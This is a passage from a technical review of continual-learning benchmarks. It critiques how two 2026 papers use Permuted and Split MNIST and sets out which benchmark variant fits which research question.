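Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) still use Permuted MNIST as their main benchmark in *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning*, with 30 pixel orderings, a separate head for each and the task label given at test time. They focus on how the hidden features of each class are arranged rather than on accuracy, and compare continual training with separate training for each task and with joint training. Under EWC, the features of images from the same class were more spread out, relative to the distance between classes, than under joint training.

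The design is reasonable for that purpose, since the three kinds of training use the same tasks and network. A second experiment repeats the analysis on 30 tasks from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, but leaves out EWC, so the finding about EWC rests on shuffled digits alone. Both experiments supply the task label, so neither shows what happens to the features when the network has to choose among classes from different tasks.

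Fan (2026), in *Learning to Access Computation*, uses both MNIST tests at a much smaller scale, with 250 training and 120 test images per class, a head for each task and a single random seed. Fan's method first changes which parts of the network work together, and rewrites the shared weights only if that isn't enough. On Split MNIST it scored 91.8 percent, below the unprotected baseline's 95.8, but it moved the shared weights about a third as far.

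Fan presents this as a proof of concept, and the experiment can support the claim that the method changes the weights less in this setup. It can't show that the method protects old knowledge better than the alternatives, because the baseline forgot little. The baseline's accuracy of 95.8 percent and EWC's 96.6 percent differ by only nine of the 1,200 test images. The paper also divides accuracy by the amount of weight change to get an efficiency score. On Split MNIST, the highest score goes to a version that reached only 66 percent on two-way questions, so a network can score well by learning very little.

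### Rules for using the tests

The right version depends on the question.

| Question | What to run | What the result can support | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the method tell apart classes that arrive at different times? | Split MNIST with ten shared outputs and no task label | Dropping a method that fails | Plain replay, a linear classifier on random features, and the same network scored with the task label |
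| Does the method keep learning? | Permuted MNIST with hundreds of orderings and no task signal | Whether the network still adapts to new inputs | Accuracy on every task, a network reset before each task, random-label tasks and Continual ImageNet |
| Does task similarity change the result? | Permuted MNIST with shuffled squares of several sizes | How forgetting depends on similarity | Results for a narrow and a wide network |
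| Does the code work? | Multi-headed Split MNIST | That the method runs | Separate small networks of the same total size |

If a method passes Split MNIST, researchers should claim only that it is worth testing on photographs. If it passes Permuted MNIST, they should claim only plasticity, since a network can keep learning new pixel orderings while forgetting all the old ones. To measure forgetting as well, they can retest the network on a few early orderings at the end, without further training.

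If a long run takes too much compute, it is better to show fewer images per task than to cut the number of tasks, because the decline builds up from one task to the next. Dohare and colleagues found it even when the pixel order changed every 10,000 images.
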